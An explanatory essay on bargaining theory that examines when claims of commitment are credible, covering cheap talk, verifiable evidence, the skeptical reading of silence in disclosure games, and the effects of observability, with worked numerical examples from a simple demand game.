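# When commitments can be proven: what an unproven claim of commitment reveals

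## Commitments, bluffs and proofs

In bargaining theory, a commitment is an arrangement that makes an agent carry out a stated course of action even if it would later prefer not to. For example, a buyer's representative is committed if they have orders to pay no more than a fixed sum and cannot reach head office before the deadline. The representative may think a slightly higher price is well worth paying but cannot pay it, so a seller who knows this can only accept the sum or lose the sale. A committed agent may therefore get a better deal than one that is free to compromise.

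Any agent can claim to be committed, whether or not it is. Suppose two agents have ten units to divide, and one announces, "I cannot accept less than 7." It may have a real constraint, or it may be bluffing and willing to settle for 5. How far the other agent should believe the claim depends largely on whether an agent with a real constraint could have proved it.

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), language models bargain as buyers and sellers by exchanging free-text messages and price offers, and each writes down its strategy in a note that its opponent never sees. Human negotiators can't show each other their thoughts, but an AI agent's code, funds and hardware might be open to inspection. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on bargaining between advanced AI systems, considers agents that read each other's source code or let a trusted third party read it, though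 it also notes that large neural networks may be too opaque for this.

### Why an agent would bind itself

Losing options can help a bargainer, as the economist Thomas Schelling showed in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) with the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer would like to pay $16,000, but saying so achieves little, since both sides know that the buyer would go higher if pressed. So the buyer makes an irrevocable and enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to the buyer, so the buyer would walk away. A seller who sees the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house. When a bargainer wants the other side to believe something false, Schelling's advice is to "make it true",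 as the buyer does here by making $16,000 the actual limit.

Schelling pointed out that the device is fragile. The seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. If the seller can make this offer, the price is negotiable again. The bet must also be visible to the seller. A buyer who bets in secret gives up the freedom to pay $17,000 and gains nothing, because the seller will bargain as before.

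Without such a device, a threat is hard to believe, as Myerson (2009) explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*. A threat is useful only for its effect on the other side's choice. Once the other side has chosen, carrying out the threat usually brings no benefit and may harm the party that made it, so an opponent who thinks ahead has reason to doubt it from the start. Myerson notes that reputation can sometimes make a threat believable, because a party that expects further dealings may follow through to avoid spoiling the relationship. Strangers who meet only once don't have this reason to follow through.

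Another of Schelling's examples is close to the case of the agent demanding 7. Some people in a population belong to a cult that treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If everyone knows who the members are, the members have the advantage, because a member who says "$16,000, cross my heart" has made a final offer, while a non-member who names a price is only bargaining. But if membership is private, non-members can say the same words, and they have every reason to.

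### Cheap talk and hard evidence

Economists call statements of this kind cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define it as messages that are costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. The speaker loses nothing by making the statement and remains free to act against it, and others cannot check whether it is true. Cheap talk can still be useful, and Farrell and Rabin show when it works.

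In Farrell and Rabin's example, a firm wants to place a new employee, Sally, in one of two jobs. The demanding job suits her if her ability is high, and the undemanding one suits her if it is low. Only Sally knows her ability. If she would be bored in the undemanding job with high ability and overwhelmed in the demanding job with low ability, she can tell the firm which she has. She has no reason to lie, and the firm has no reason to doubt her. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-signaling, meaning that the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true.

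If the demanding job instead pays better, so that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she would say "My ability is high" in either case, and the firm would learn nothing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the cases between these extremes, where the speaker wants to exaggerate somewhat but not without limit. The speaker can then, in effect, name a range in which the true value lies, and the ranges get coarser as the two sides' interests move apart.

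Hard evidence, or proof, is a message that an agent can send only if it is true of that agent. Wolitzky's lecture notes (2024, *Lecture 4*) contrast this with cheap talk, where the speaker can choose from the same messages whatever the truth is. Schelling's examples of proof are a reputable doctor's report on one's health and a set of audited accounts. If the doctor is honest, only a healthy person can produce a report of good health.

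This does not oblige anyone to be forthcoming. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, model a verifiable message as a set of possibilities that must include the true one, so the message is true but may not be the whole truth. For an agent that is either committed or flexible (ready to back down if the other side resists), there are three such messages: "I am committed", "I am flexible", and "I am one or the other". Only a committed agent can send the first. Both kinds can send the last, which amounts to silence. Agents limited to hard evidence can therefore withhold information but cannot lie, as they could in cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats hard evidence and cheap talk as the ends of a continuum. Real proofs often fall between the two, since they may take money or effort to produce or be open to forgery.

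### The demand game

In a simple version of the problem, a sender and a receiver have 10 units to divide. The sender demands 7, and the receiver either accepts the remaining 3 or resists. If the receiver resists, a flexible sender drops the demand and they split the units equally, but a committed sender keeps to it and neither gets anything. Only the sender knows whether it is committed. The table lists the sender's payoff first.

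| | Receiver accepts | Receiver resists |
|---|---|---|
| Committed sender | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Flexible sender | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Write q for the probability, in the receiver's eyes, that the sender is committed. Accepting gives the receiver 3 for certain. Resisting gives 5 if the sender turns out to be flexible, which has probability 1 − q, and 0 otherwise, so on average it gives 5(1 − q). The receiver does at least as well by accepting when

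3 ≥ 5(1 − q), that is, when q ≥ 0.4.

This value, 0.4, is the receiver's acceptance threshold, the lowest probability of real commitment at which it prefers to give in. At exactly 0.4 the two options are worth the same, and the game here counts that as acceptance. The receiver can hand over 7 units even when it thinks the sender is probably bluffing, because it loses 3 units by refusing a committed sender and only 2 by giving in to a flexible one.

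The threshold rises with the size of the demand. For a demand of d units, with d between 5 and 10, the same calculation gives (d − 5)/5, so a demand of 6 needs a probability of only 0.2 and a demand of 9 needs 0.8. A more destructive conflict lowers the threshold. If a collapse left the receiver with a loss of 5 units instead of with nothing, a probability of 0.2 would be enough to make it accept a demand of 7.

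What the receiver believes before it hears anything is its prior. It might come from experience, say from knowing that three in ten agents of this sort turn out to be bound. What it believes after hearing the sender is its posterior, and the threshold applies to the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two. If p is the prior, c is the share of committed senders that make a given claim, and f is the share of flexible senders that make it, then

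posterior = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

A claim raises the receiver's estimate only if committed senders make it more often than flexible ones do.

### When only claims are possible

Suppose the sender can talk but cannot prove anything. A committed sender gets 7 if the receiver accepts and 0 if it resists. A flexible sender gets 7 and 5 in the same cases. Both do better when the receiver accepts, so both would use whatever claim made acceptance most likely. If that claim is "I cannot accept less than 7", every sender makes it, so c and f are both 1 and the formula returns the prior unchanged.

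Wolitzky shows generally that when a sender always wants the receiver to take the same one of two actions, no equilibrium is informative. In an equilibrium here, neither side can gain by changing its own behavior, and beliefs follow Bayes' rule. An agent gains nothing by adding that it is deadly serious or describing in detail the contract that binds it, because a flexible agent can say the same things just as easily. Theorists call an equilibrium babbling when the listener ignores everything it hears. Farrell and Rabin think such an equilibrium is absurd where Sally's interests match the firm's, since the firm would have to misunderstand plain English. In the demand game, however, the receiver understands the claim and still has no reason to change its mind.

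The outcome therefore depends only on the prior. A prior of 0.5 is above the receiver's threshold, so the receiver accepts. Every flexible sender bluffs successfully and gets 7 units, instead of the 5 it would have got if the receiver had resisted. The receiver gets 3 each time. If it could tell the senders apart, it would get 3 from the committed half and 5 from the flexible half, an average of 4.

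With a prior of 0.3, the receiver resists because it expects 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 units from resisting and only 3 from giving in. Flexible senders settle for 5, the same as if they had admitted they were flexible. Committed senders, three in every ten, are telling the truth, but both they and the receivers that face them get nothing. On average, 3 of the 10 units are lost. These conflicts happen even though resisting is the receiver's best choice given what it knows.

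This result may hold less firmly for real agents, because it assumes that flexible senders bluff whenever bluffing pays. Farrell and Rabin concede that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. Take the prior of 0.3 and suppose that only half of the flexible senders make the false claim. The posterior after a claim is then 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35), or about 0.46, and the receiver should accept. Claims remain persuasive as long as no more than about 64 percent of flexible senders are willing to bluff. But each honest flexible sender forgoes the 2 units it could have gained by bluffing. If enough of them notice and start to bluff, the share of bluffers passes 64 percent and claims stop persuading the receiver, even when they come from senders that are really bound.

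Whether talk is credible also depends on the structure of the game. In an example from Wolitzky's notes, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller values either sale equally, so it can credibly say which good is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. The demand game has no such neutral subject, because the receiver cares about one fact and every sender wants it to believe the same thing. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes in its literature review that track records and repeated dealings can also make talk credible. The demand game leaves them out so that credibility depends only on what the sender can say or prove in a single meeting.

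When the receiver can observe only claims, real commitment never earns more than pretended commitment. With a prior of 0.5, the committed and flexible senders both earn 7. With a prior of 0.3, the committed sender earns 0 and the flexible one earns 5. An agent free to choose, like Schelling's buyer, would therefore have no reason to bind itself, and if binding took any money or effort, it would have a reason not to. The committed senders in the game must be committed for some other reason, such as fixed instructions from a principal or a design decision made before anyone knew who the opponent would be.

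Proof would change these numbers, but not everyone would benefit. If the receiver could tell who is committed, a committed sender facing a prior of 0.3 would get 7 instead of 0, and the receiver's average would rise from 3.5 to 4.4. Flexible senders would get 5 under either prior. They would lose nothing at 0.3, but they would lose 2 units at 0.5, where they had benefited from the receiver's uncertainty. Flexible senders cannot send the proof, and once committed senders begin to send it, the receiver has to decide what to infer when an agent claims to be committed without proving it.

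## Why silence is read as bad news

Economists first studied missing proof in markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. If sellers cannot show quality, good and bad items fetch the same price, which is a poor deal for anyone selling a better-than-average item. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, found that certification "unravels from the top down", starting with the best goods. Hart and Grossman (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, developed a related result for company takeovers. A year later, Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, independently produced the general results, showing that a seller who can prove quality for free gains nothing by hiding it.

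Grossman's simplest example is a box that can hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and is not allowed to lie about it, but can use a vague label or none. A buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". Likewise, the buyer should read "at least six" as exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have written "at least seven" and charged more.

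Buyers who reason this way assume that the product is the worst one consistent with what the seller has disclosed. This is the skeptical inference, and Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". The inference follows from the seller's incentives and doesn't depend on a low opinion of the seller's character.

### How silence loses its value

Suppose quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and buyers pay a dollar for each unit of quality they expect. Each seller can prove its exact quality for free or stay silent.

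If buyers inferred nothing from silence, they would pay $50 for an item of unproven quality. Every seller above 50 would then do better by proving its quality. Only sellers between 0 and 50 would stay silent, and their average quality is 25, so buyers should offer $25. That gives sellers between 25 and 50 a reason to prove their quality too. Once they do, the offer falls to $12.50, then $6.25, and so on. The seventh offer is below $1, and the offers keep falling toward zero.

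Buyers can work through these steps by reasoning, without first making a series of bad purchases. Grossman deliberately assumes that the seller has no long-term relationship with the buyer, because a seller without one has the strongest incentive to mislead. A buyer who works through the steps before making an offer will pay a silent seller nothing, and a seller who expects this will disclose straight away. The exception is a seller with quality 0, which may stay silent because it gets the same price either way, but buyers still learn its quality.

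### Why no silent group survives

The conclusion does not depend on the numbers that produce the halving in the example. If sellers of several different qualities all stayed silent, buyers could not tell them apart and would pay a price based on the group's average quality. The best seller in the group is above that average, so it could get a higher price by proving its quality. It would therefore not stay silent, so this cannot be an equilibrium.

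Vague statements fail for the same reason. If a seller proves only that its quality is at one of three levels, the buyer can reason that a seller at the top level would have proved it was at the top. Once the buyer rules out the top level, the same reasoning rules out the middle one, leaving only the lowest.

In lecture slides on company managers who may disclose their firm's value, Jiang, in *Communication games between managers and market*, gives the argument as an equation. Let v\* be the highest value at which a manager stays silent. A manager at that point must be indifferent between disclosing, which earns v\*, and silence, which earns the average value of the silent firms. So

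v\* = E[v | v ≤ v\*],

where the right-hand side is the average of all values up to v\*. When values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that average is v\*/2, and a number can equal half of itself only if it is 0.

Milgrom's proof compares averages across all sellers. In the market above, no seller accepts a price below its true quality, because it could prove that quality instead. Buyers who follow Bayes' rule can be wrong about individual sellers but not about sellers on average, so the average price equals the average quality. Since no seller gets less than its quality, none can get more without pushing the average price above the average quality.

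The proof also depends on buyers responding to evidence. Milgrom notes that the game has another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the buyer ignores the salesman, but he rejects it as unnatural because the buyer would have to disregard even precise and relevant evidence. The proof therefore uses a stricter concept, sequential equilibrium, in which the buyer must respond sensibly to any report, including an unexpected one.

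### What the argument assumes

Six conditions support the argument, and each one keeps a particular step in place.

| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Disclosure is free | A seller slightly above the silent group's average may pay more for proof than it gains, so it stays silent |
| Disclosure is truthful | Bad sellers can make the same statements as good ones, so a good seller cannot separate itself |
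| The receiver knows that the sender holds evidence | Silence may come from a good sender with nothing to show, so the receiver should not assume the worst |
| Every sender wants the receiver to think better of it | Some good senders prefer to hide, and silence may have no clear worst meaning |
| The receiver responds to every improvement in its beliefs | The best silent sender may gain nothing by disclosing |
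| The receiver draws the inference | Silence keeps its average price, and bad senders have no reason to speak |

*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure remains an equilibrium if costs are small enough that no sender's cost exceeds the value its proof would reveal, though partial disclosure may also be an equilibrium.

Grossman relies on guarantees to keep disclosure truthful. A diamond seller can promise in writing to take the stone back if an independent party finds it lighter than stated. Because an honest seller loses nothing by making this promise, buyers can treat any statement without a guarantee as silence. Guarantees work for a diamond's weight or the number of oranges in a box, but not for a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", because nobody could settle whether it was true.

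Grossman shows that a warranty can replace proof of quality when quality is too hard to check but its consequences are easy to see. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built, for example, but will notice if it breaks down. With a full warranty, the buyer is equally well off whether or not the car breaks down, so its quality no longer matters to them. A seller would offer less only if that were more profitable, and because the full warranty is already efficient, any extra profit must come at the buyer's expense. A buyer who understands this refuses the weaker warranty.

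The condition about evidence is strong. Milgrom points out that the buyer in the model can, in effect, verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Without that ability, the buyer cannot tell a salesman who is hiding a bad test result from one who never ran the test.

Silence can also be weaker evidence of bad news when the receiver has limited attention. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts about a product, say three out of ten. In one equilibrium, the salesman presents the three most favorable facts, and the buyer assumes the other seven are no better than the weakest of those three. The buyer is still skeptical but does not assume the worst about them, because the salesman would have to leave out seven facts even if the product were excellent.

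A receiver that doesn't draw the inference can lose money. In the market with qualities from 0 to 100, a buyer who always pays $50 for silence attracts silent sellers whose average quality is 25, and overpays by $25 on average. A buyer who reasons one step further pays $25, attracts sellers with an average quality of 12.5, and overpays by $12.50. Each further step halves the loss. A receiver that is only partly skeptical avoids some of the loss, but the worst senders can still profit from silence.

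### Senders who want to pass for one another

In the seller's market, the worst reading of silence is obvious because every seller wants to appear better than it is. Later papers extended the argument to more complicated situations. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers several parties trying to influence one decision-maker. If their interests conflict enough, the decision-maker can be less skeptical, because one party will reveal what another would rather hide. *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) studies agents that can make certifiable statements before they play a game, and gives sufficient conditions for all of them to reveal everything they know.

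Much of this work still assumed that each agent wants to exaggerate in only one direction. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014) found a weaker condition in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*. A sender's type is the private fact that others want to know about it, such as its quality. We can draw an arrow from type A to type B whenever a sender of type A would gain if everyone took it for type B. In the seller's market, every arrow runs from a lower quality to a higher one.

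When several types could have sent a vague message, the receiver attributes it to a worst-case type, meaning one that none of the others wants to pass for. The others then gain nothing by being vague. Hagenbach and colleagues use this as a general definition of skepticism, and it can apply even when the types have no natural order from bad to good.

Suppose job applicants are junior, mid-level or senior. A junior applicant would like to pass for mid-level but not for senior, because the senior job would be too hard. A mid-level applicant would like to pass for senior. Nobody wants to appear less experienced, so an employer can safely assume that an applicant who offers no evidence is junior. Mid-level and senior applicants will then prove their experience, even though junior applicants do not want to pass for senior.

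The method fails when the arrows form a cycle. A weak pool player may want to look strong to put off challengers, while a strong one wants to look weak to attract bets. If others take silence as a sign of weakness, strong players stay silent, and if they take it as a sign of strength, weak players do, so neither reading gets both types to reveal themselves.

Without cycles, every finite group of types contains a worst-case type, one that no other type in the group wants to pass for. We can find it by starting with any type, moving to another that wants to pass for it, and repeating. The search can't return to an earlier type, because that would be a cycle, so it must end at a worst-case type.

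Each type of sender must also have suitable evidence, meaning a message that no other type wanting to pass for it could send. Exact proof is enough but not always necessary. In the seller's market, a seller at 60 needs only proof that quality is "at least 60", because the sellers that would like to pass for it are all below 60 and cannot produce this proof. With suitable evidence and no cycles, an equilibrium exists in which every type reveals itself. Hagenbach and colleagues apply the result to voters who share evidence before a vote, among other cases.

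### When other outcomes are possible

A game with a fully revealing equilibrium may also have other equilibria, so agents may not end up in the fully revealing one. Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, gives conditions under which full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome. The sender must be able to prove any true statement and must either always want a higher response or always want a lower one, and the receiver must have diminishing marginal utility. Milgrom's buyer, for example, gains less from each additional unit and can buy any quantity, so it buys a little more whenever its estimate of quality rises a little.

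Many choices are less flexible. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, consider a buyer who can buy nothing, a product, or the product bundled with an add-on. Quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The buyer wants the bundle if expected quality is at least 75, only the product if it is between 50 and 75, and nothing if it is below 50. If the seller profits only from the bundle, sellers with quality from 50 to 100 can all send the same message, "at least 50". Their average quality is 75, so the buyer takes the bundle.

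In this case the best silent seller has no reason to disclose its quality. A seller with quality 90 already sells the bundle, which is the most the buyer can buy. Its silence also lets a seller with quality 55 sell a bundle that a fully informed buyer would refuse. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium of this game, and it is better for the buyer.

The ability to prove quality still limits how much sellers can withhold. Suppose the product alone earns 60 percent of the profit on the bundle. If a seller could commit to a disclosure policy before learning its quality, the most profitable policy would be to sell the product alone at qualities from about 17 to 83. Without that commitment, a seller with quality 80 would prove it and sell the bundle instead. In the most profitable equilibrium, only sellers with qualities from 25 to 75 sell the product alone, and none of them could earn more by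 proving their quality and selling the bundle.

When the receiver has only two actions, this limit does not reduce the sender's best possible result. Titova and Zhang show that, in some equilibrium, the sender does as well as if it had fixed its disclosure policy in advance. The receiver in the demand game also has only two actions, so the standard result for sellers does not guarantee full disclosure there.

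Multiple equilibria can also arise when the receiver already has information about the sender. Harbaugh and To (2017), in *False Modesty*, study senders that cannot prove exactly how good they are but can show a certificate if their quality meets some standard. Suppose the standard is 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the receiver also has a rough signal of quality, which is more often favorable for better senders. In their example, if nobody shows the certificate, a sender with quality 40 can expect an estimate of about 47. If the receiver believes that only barely qualified senders would show the certificate, showing it leads to an estimate of only 40. The sender therefore hides it, and better senders have even more reason to do so.

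In Harbaugh and To's example, this outcome disappears if the standard is above 50, or if there are two certificates, at 40 and 60. They also report that 33 of 121 economics faculty at universities without doctoral programs used a formal title in their voicemail greeting, compared with 6 of 128 at universities with them. This fits the model, though departments may simply have different customs.

If a game has several equilibria, theorists can ask which ones rest on reasonable beliefs. Gieczewski and Titova (2026) propose a test in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*. An equilibrium fails if some group of sender types could announce a joint change in what its members disclose, provided that only those members are able and willing to make the change and that all of them gain if the receiver believes the announcement. In the equilibria that pass, the group that can obtain the highest payoff forms first,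 then the group that can obtain the highest payoff among the remaining types, and so on. In the seller's market, this means that the best seller separates first, followed by the second best, just as in unraveling.

The test also shows what senders may leave out. Gieczewski and Titova describe a sender that gains when the receiver thinks its quality is high but loses when the receiver learns anything about an unrelated trait. If everyone stays silent, each sender gets a payoff of about 0.71. A high-quality sender gets −1 if it reveals everything and 1 if it proves only its quality. High-quality senders could therefore announce that they will prove only their high quality, which low-quality senders cannot do. The equilibrium in which everyone stays silent therefore fails the test, as does the one in which everyone reveals everything.

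Some games have no equilibrium that passes. At least one passes if, whenever two groups pool, their payoff lies between what each would get separately, as it does when buyers pay for expected quality. If different pooling groups also earn different payoffs, essentially only one equilibrium passes.

In another example, skepticism fails the test altogether. A centrist incumbent learns whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would be better for a voter, and can prove it or stay silent. The two possibilities are equally likely. The voter gets 1 from the better challenger, 0 from the worse one and 0.9 from the incumbent. A voter who learns which challenger is better elects that challenger, but one who learns nothing keeps the incumbent, since a random challenger would give only 0.5 on average. The incumbent therefore wants to stay silent whichever challenger is better.

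Full disclosure is still an equilibrium. If the voter takes silence to mean that the left-wing challenger is better, a silent incumbent loses anyway and gains nothing by withholding the evidence. The no-cycle condition also holds, because an incumbent who loses in either case has no reason to pass for the other type. But the voter has no good reason to take silence as evidence for the left-wing challenger, since the incumbent has the same motive for silence in both cases. If the incumbent announced that it would stay silent whatever it had learned, and the voter believed this, it would gain in both cases. The test therefore leaves only the equilibrium in which the incumbent says nothing and wins. Skepticism is better justified in the seller's market, where a low-quality seller gains more from silence than a high-quality one.

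## Applying the argument to commitments

We can apply the seller's argument to bargaining by replacing "high quality" with "bound to its demand". A committed sender wants the receiver to know it is committed, just as the seller of a good item wants buyers to know its quality. A flexible sender also wants the receiver to believe it is committed. Suppose a committed sender in the demand game can prove its commitment without reducing its payoff, and nobody can forge the proof.

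A receiver that sees proof knows that resisting would leave it with nothing, so it accepts and gets 3. If every committed sender offers proof, unproven claims come only from flexible senders, and the receiver gets 5 by resisting them. No sender can then do better by behaving differently. If a committed sender withheld its proof, the receiver would resist and the sender would get 0 instead of 7. A flexible sender has no proof to offer. Unraveling takes one step here because there are only two kinds of sender, while it took many steps in the seller's market because there were many levels of quality.

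The table compares this outcome with what happens when senders can only make claims.

| | Prior 0.5, claims only | Prior 0.5, free proof | Prior 0.3, claims only | Prior 0.3, free proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed sender | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Flexible sender | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Receiver, on average | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Bargains that end in conflict | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |

At a prior of 0.5, every bargain already succeeded without proof, so proof only moves units from flexible senders to receivers. At a prior of 0.3, proof saves an average of 3 units per bargain by preventing conflict. Committed senders gain 2.1 of those units and receivers gain the other 0.9.

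### An equilibrium in which nobody offers proof

When the prior probability of commitment is 0.3, the only stable outcome is the one in which every committed sender proves their commitment. If some committed senders stayed silent, the receiver would put the chance that a silent sender was committed at 0.3 or less, and would resist. Each silent committed sender would then switch to offering proof.

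At a prior of 0.4 or more, there is another equilibrium. Suppose the prior is 0.5 and every sender claims to be committed without proving it. The receiver accepts, just as it did when proof was impossible. A committed sender gets 7 and would get no more by proving its commitment, because it already has everything it asked for. A silent seller of good items, by contrast, could raise its price by disclosing their quality.

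Titova and Zhang give two conditions for checking such an outcome. Incentive compatibility requires each type of sender to get at least what it would get by revealing itself fully. This holds here because committed senders get 7 either way and flexible senders get 7 instead of 5. Obedience requires the receiver's action to be its best choice given the mix of senders that leads to it. Acceptance meets this condition whenever the prior is at least 0.4. Titova and Zhang prove that an outcome that meets both conditions is an equilibrium outcome, as long as each type of sender always gets the same response. In their model the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's action, whereas here resistance lowers a committed sender's payoff more than a flexible sender's. The reasoning still applies because both types prefer acceptance.

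The same conditions rule out the wasteful outcome at a prior of 0.3. If everyone stays silent and the receiver resists, a committed sender gets 0 but could get 7 by proving its commitment. When proof is free, committed senders can therefore always avoid being disbelieved, though receivers may still be bluffed.

The equilibrium without proof can survive even if some committed senders offer proof. At a prior of 0.5, the receiver keeps accepting unproven claims as long as at least two-thirds of committed senders withhold proof. If only half withheld it, the chance that an unproven claim was true would fall to one-third, the receiver would resist, and the remaining committed senders would have to offer proof too. At a prior of 0.8, the receiver accepts unproven claims even if only one-sixth of committed senders withhold proof.

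Committed senders gain nothing by withholding proof, though, and they take a risk. A sender that proves its commitment gets 7 for certain, while one that relies on a claim gets 7 only if the receiver accepts it. If one receiver in a hundred resists unproven claims, a committed sender that withholds proof gets 6.93 on average. A sender that is unsure how the receiver will react should therefore offer proof if doing so doesn't reduce its payoff, although even a small reduction could make withholding proof the better choice.

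### When concessions come in degrees

The equilibrium without proof depends on the receiver having only two options. Many bargainers can concede a little more to an opponent that seems a little more firmly bound. Let commitment strength be the probability that a sender will carry out its stated course when resisted. If the receiver believes that this probability is s, it expects 5(1 − s) from resisting, so it will accept any demand up to

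5 + 5s.

This is the earlier formula for the acceptance threshold, rearranged. Suppose the sender shows whatever evidence it has and then demands the most the receiver will accept. For simplicity, assume the receiver infers nothing from the size of the demand.

Suppose strength is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and each sender can prove its own strength for free. If nobody offered proof, the receiver would assume an average strength of 0.5 and concede 7.5 units. A sender with strength 0.9 could get 9.5 by proving it, and every other sender above 0.5 would also gain from proof. The concession to silent senders would then fall to 6.25 and, by the same steps as in the seller's market, keep falling toward 5, the equal split that a sender gets when it admits to being flexible. Unraveling is again complete, and an unproven claim earns nothing beyond the equal split.

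The receiver gains nothing on average from this disclosure. The sender always demands the most that the receiver will accept, so the receiver gets only what it would expect to get by resisting, which averages 2.5 units whether or not senders prove their strength. The disclosure moves units from weakly bound senders to strongly bound ones.

The unraveling is more complete when the sides can divide the prize more finely. If demands must be in whole units, senders with strengths from 0.6 up to just below 1 can pool by proving only that their strength is "at least 0.6". Their average strength is 0.8, so the receiver accepts a demand of 9. Proving their exact strength would get none of them more than 9, and would get those below 0.8 only 8. Shishkin and colleagues find that games with finitely many responses can also have equilibria that give the sender any payoff between that of full disclosure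 and that of the most profitable withholding. If the sides could divide the prize into tenths of a unit, a pool of neighboring strengths in this example could be at most 0.04 wide, compared with 0.4 for whole units.

### Choosing to be bound

A good car is still good if the seller has lost its service records. Commitment is often different, because an agent can consider whether it will be able to prove a commitment before deciding whether to make it.

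A commitment that an agent cannot prove gains it nothing in the demand game and leaves the agent worse off if the other side resists, just as a secret bet would for Schelling's buyer. If the chance of resistance is one in ten, the bound sender expects 6.3 units, while a flexible sender that makes the same claim expects 6.8.

The receiver then has two reasons to doubt an unproven claim. A committed sender would probably have offered its proof, and an agent that did not expect to offer proof would probably not have committed itself. Only the first reason has a counterpart in the seller's market.

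Letting senders choose whether to commit also undermines the equilibrium without proof, which requires at least 40 percent of senders to be committed. If binding themselves takes any effort, or if there is any chance of resistance, senders that can choose will stay flexible and bluff. The share of committed senders then falls below 40 percent, and the receiver stops accepting unproven claims. So the equilibrium can last only if enough senders are bound for reasons unrelated to the bargain.

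Receivers may have less reason to welcome proof when commitment is a choice. If senders cannot prove commitments, they stay flexible and each side gets 5. If binding and proof are both free, every sender binds itself, proves it and takes 7, leaving the receiver with 3. A sender that can choose its demand could ask for almost all 10 units, since the receiver would still prefer a small share to nothing. This assumes that the receiver cannot bind itself first. When commitments already exist for other reasons, as in the table above, proof raises the receiver's average payoff at both priors.

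### Commitments that rivals cannot see

Economists have studied the same choice in markets where firms commit before they compete. Suppose two firms produce the same good at no cost, and the market price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose outputs at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16, which economists call the Cournot outcome.

Now suppose firm A first sells 3 units through a forward contract, an agreement to deliver goods later at a price fixed today. A fall in the market price no longer hurts A on those 3 units, so A has a reason to produce more. If firm B sees the contract, it expects A to produce more and cuts its own output. A then produces 6, B produces 3, and the price is 3. If the forward buyers foresaw that price and paid it, A earns 18 and B earns 9. If B cannot see the contract, it keeps producing 4. A produces 5.5, the price falls to 2.5, and A earns 13.75,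 less than it would have earned with no contract.

*Strategic forward contracting and observability* reaches this conclusion for producers in general. When rivals cannot observe forward contracts and producers do not mind risk, each producer strictly prefers not to sign any. Producers that want to hedge against price changes still sign them, so a hidden contract usually has some purpose other than influencing a rival. Ferreira (2001), in *The Role of Observability in Futures Markets*, argues that this result depends on how one models unobservability, and that other models can produce very different outcomes.

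The receiver may also observe the commitment imperfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second player observes eliminates the advantage of committing first. To see why, suppose that in the demand game binding costs the sender 0.1 units, and the receiver gets a signal, "bound" or "not bound", that is right 99 percent of the time. If the receiver is certain that the sender binds itself, it will dismiss a "not bound" signal as an error and accept anyway. The sender can then save 0.1 units by staying flexible, so the receiver's certainty was mistaken. If neither side randomizes, then in the only equilibrium the sender stays flexible and the receiver resists regardless of the signal.

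van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's result depends on excluding randomized strategies. When the noise is small, his game also has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. The same is true of the demand game with noise. In one equilibrium, the sender binds itself about 98.5 percent of the time. A "not bound" signal is then wrong in 40 percent of cases, which is exactly the acceptance threshold, and the receiver accepts about 95 percent of the time after seeing one. The sender earns just under 6.9 units, almost the same as it would with perfect observation.

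A laboratory experiment favors this more optimistic view. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tests four versions of a game like Bagwell's, each with a different signal quality, and finds no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. A small error rate in checking commitments therefore need not make them worthless.

Uncertainty about proof can also affect which commitment an agent chooses. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2018) studies an agent that chooses among projects with random outcomes and wants an observer to think well of the result. If the agent can prove the outcome only some of the time, it favors riskier projects, even those with lower average returns, because it can show a good outcome and keep quiet about a bad one.

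In the version of the demand game with graded concessions, suppose a sender can choose a safe device with a commitment strength of 0.5, or a risky one whose strength is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0. The sender learns the device's strength before bargaining but can prove it only half the time. If the receiver expects the safe device, it concedes 7.5 units to a silent sender. A sender that secretly chose the risky device would get 9.5 when it could prove a strength of 0.9, which happens a quarter of the time, and 7.5 otherwise. That averages 8, so the sender prefers the risky device. A receiver that understands this concedes only 6.5 units to a silent sender, and the sender's average falls to 7.25. The sender would have gotten 7.5 if it could have assured the receiver that it had chosen the safe device.

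### Firms that disclose their commitments

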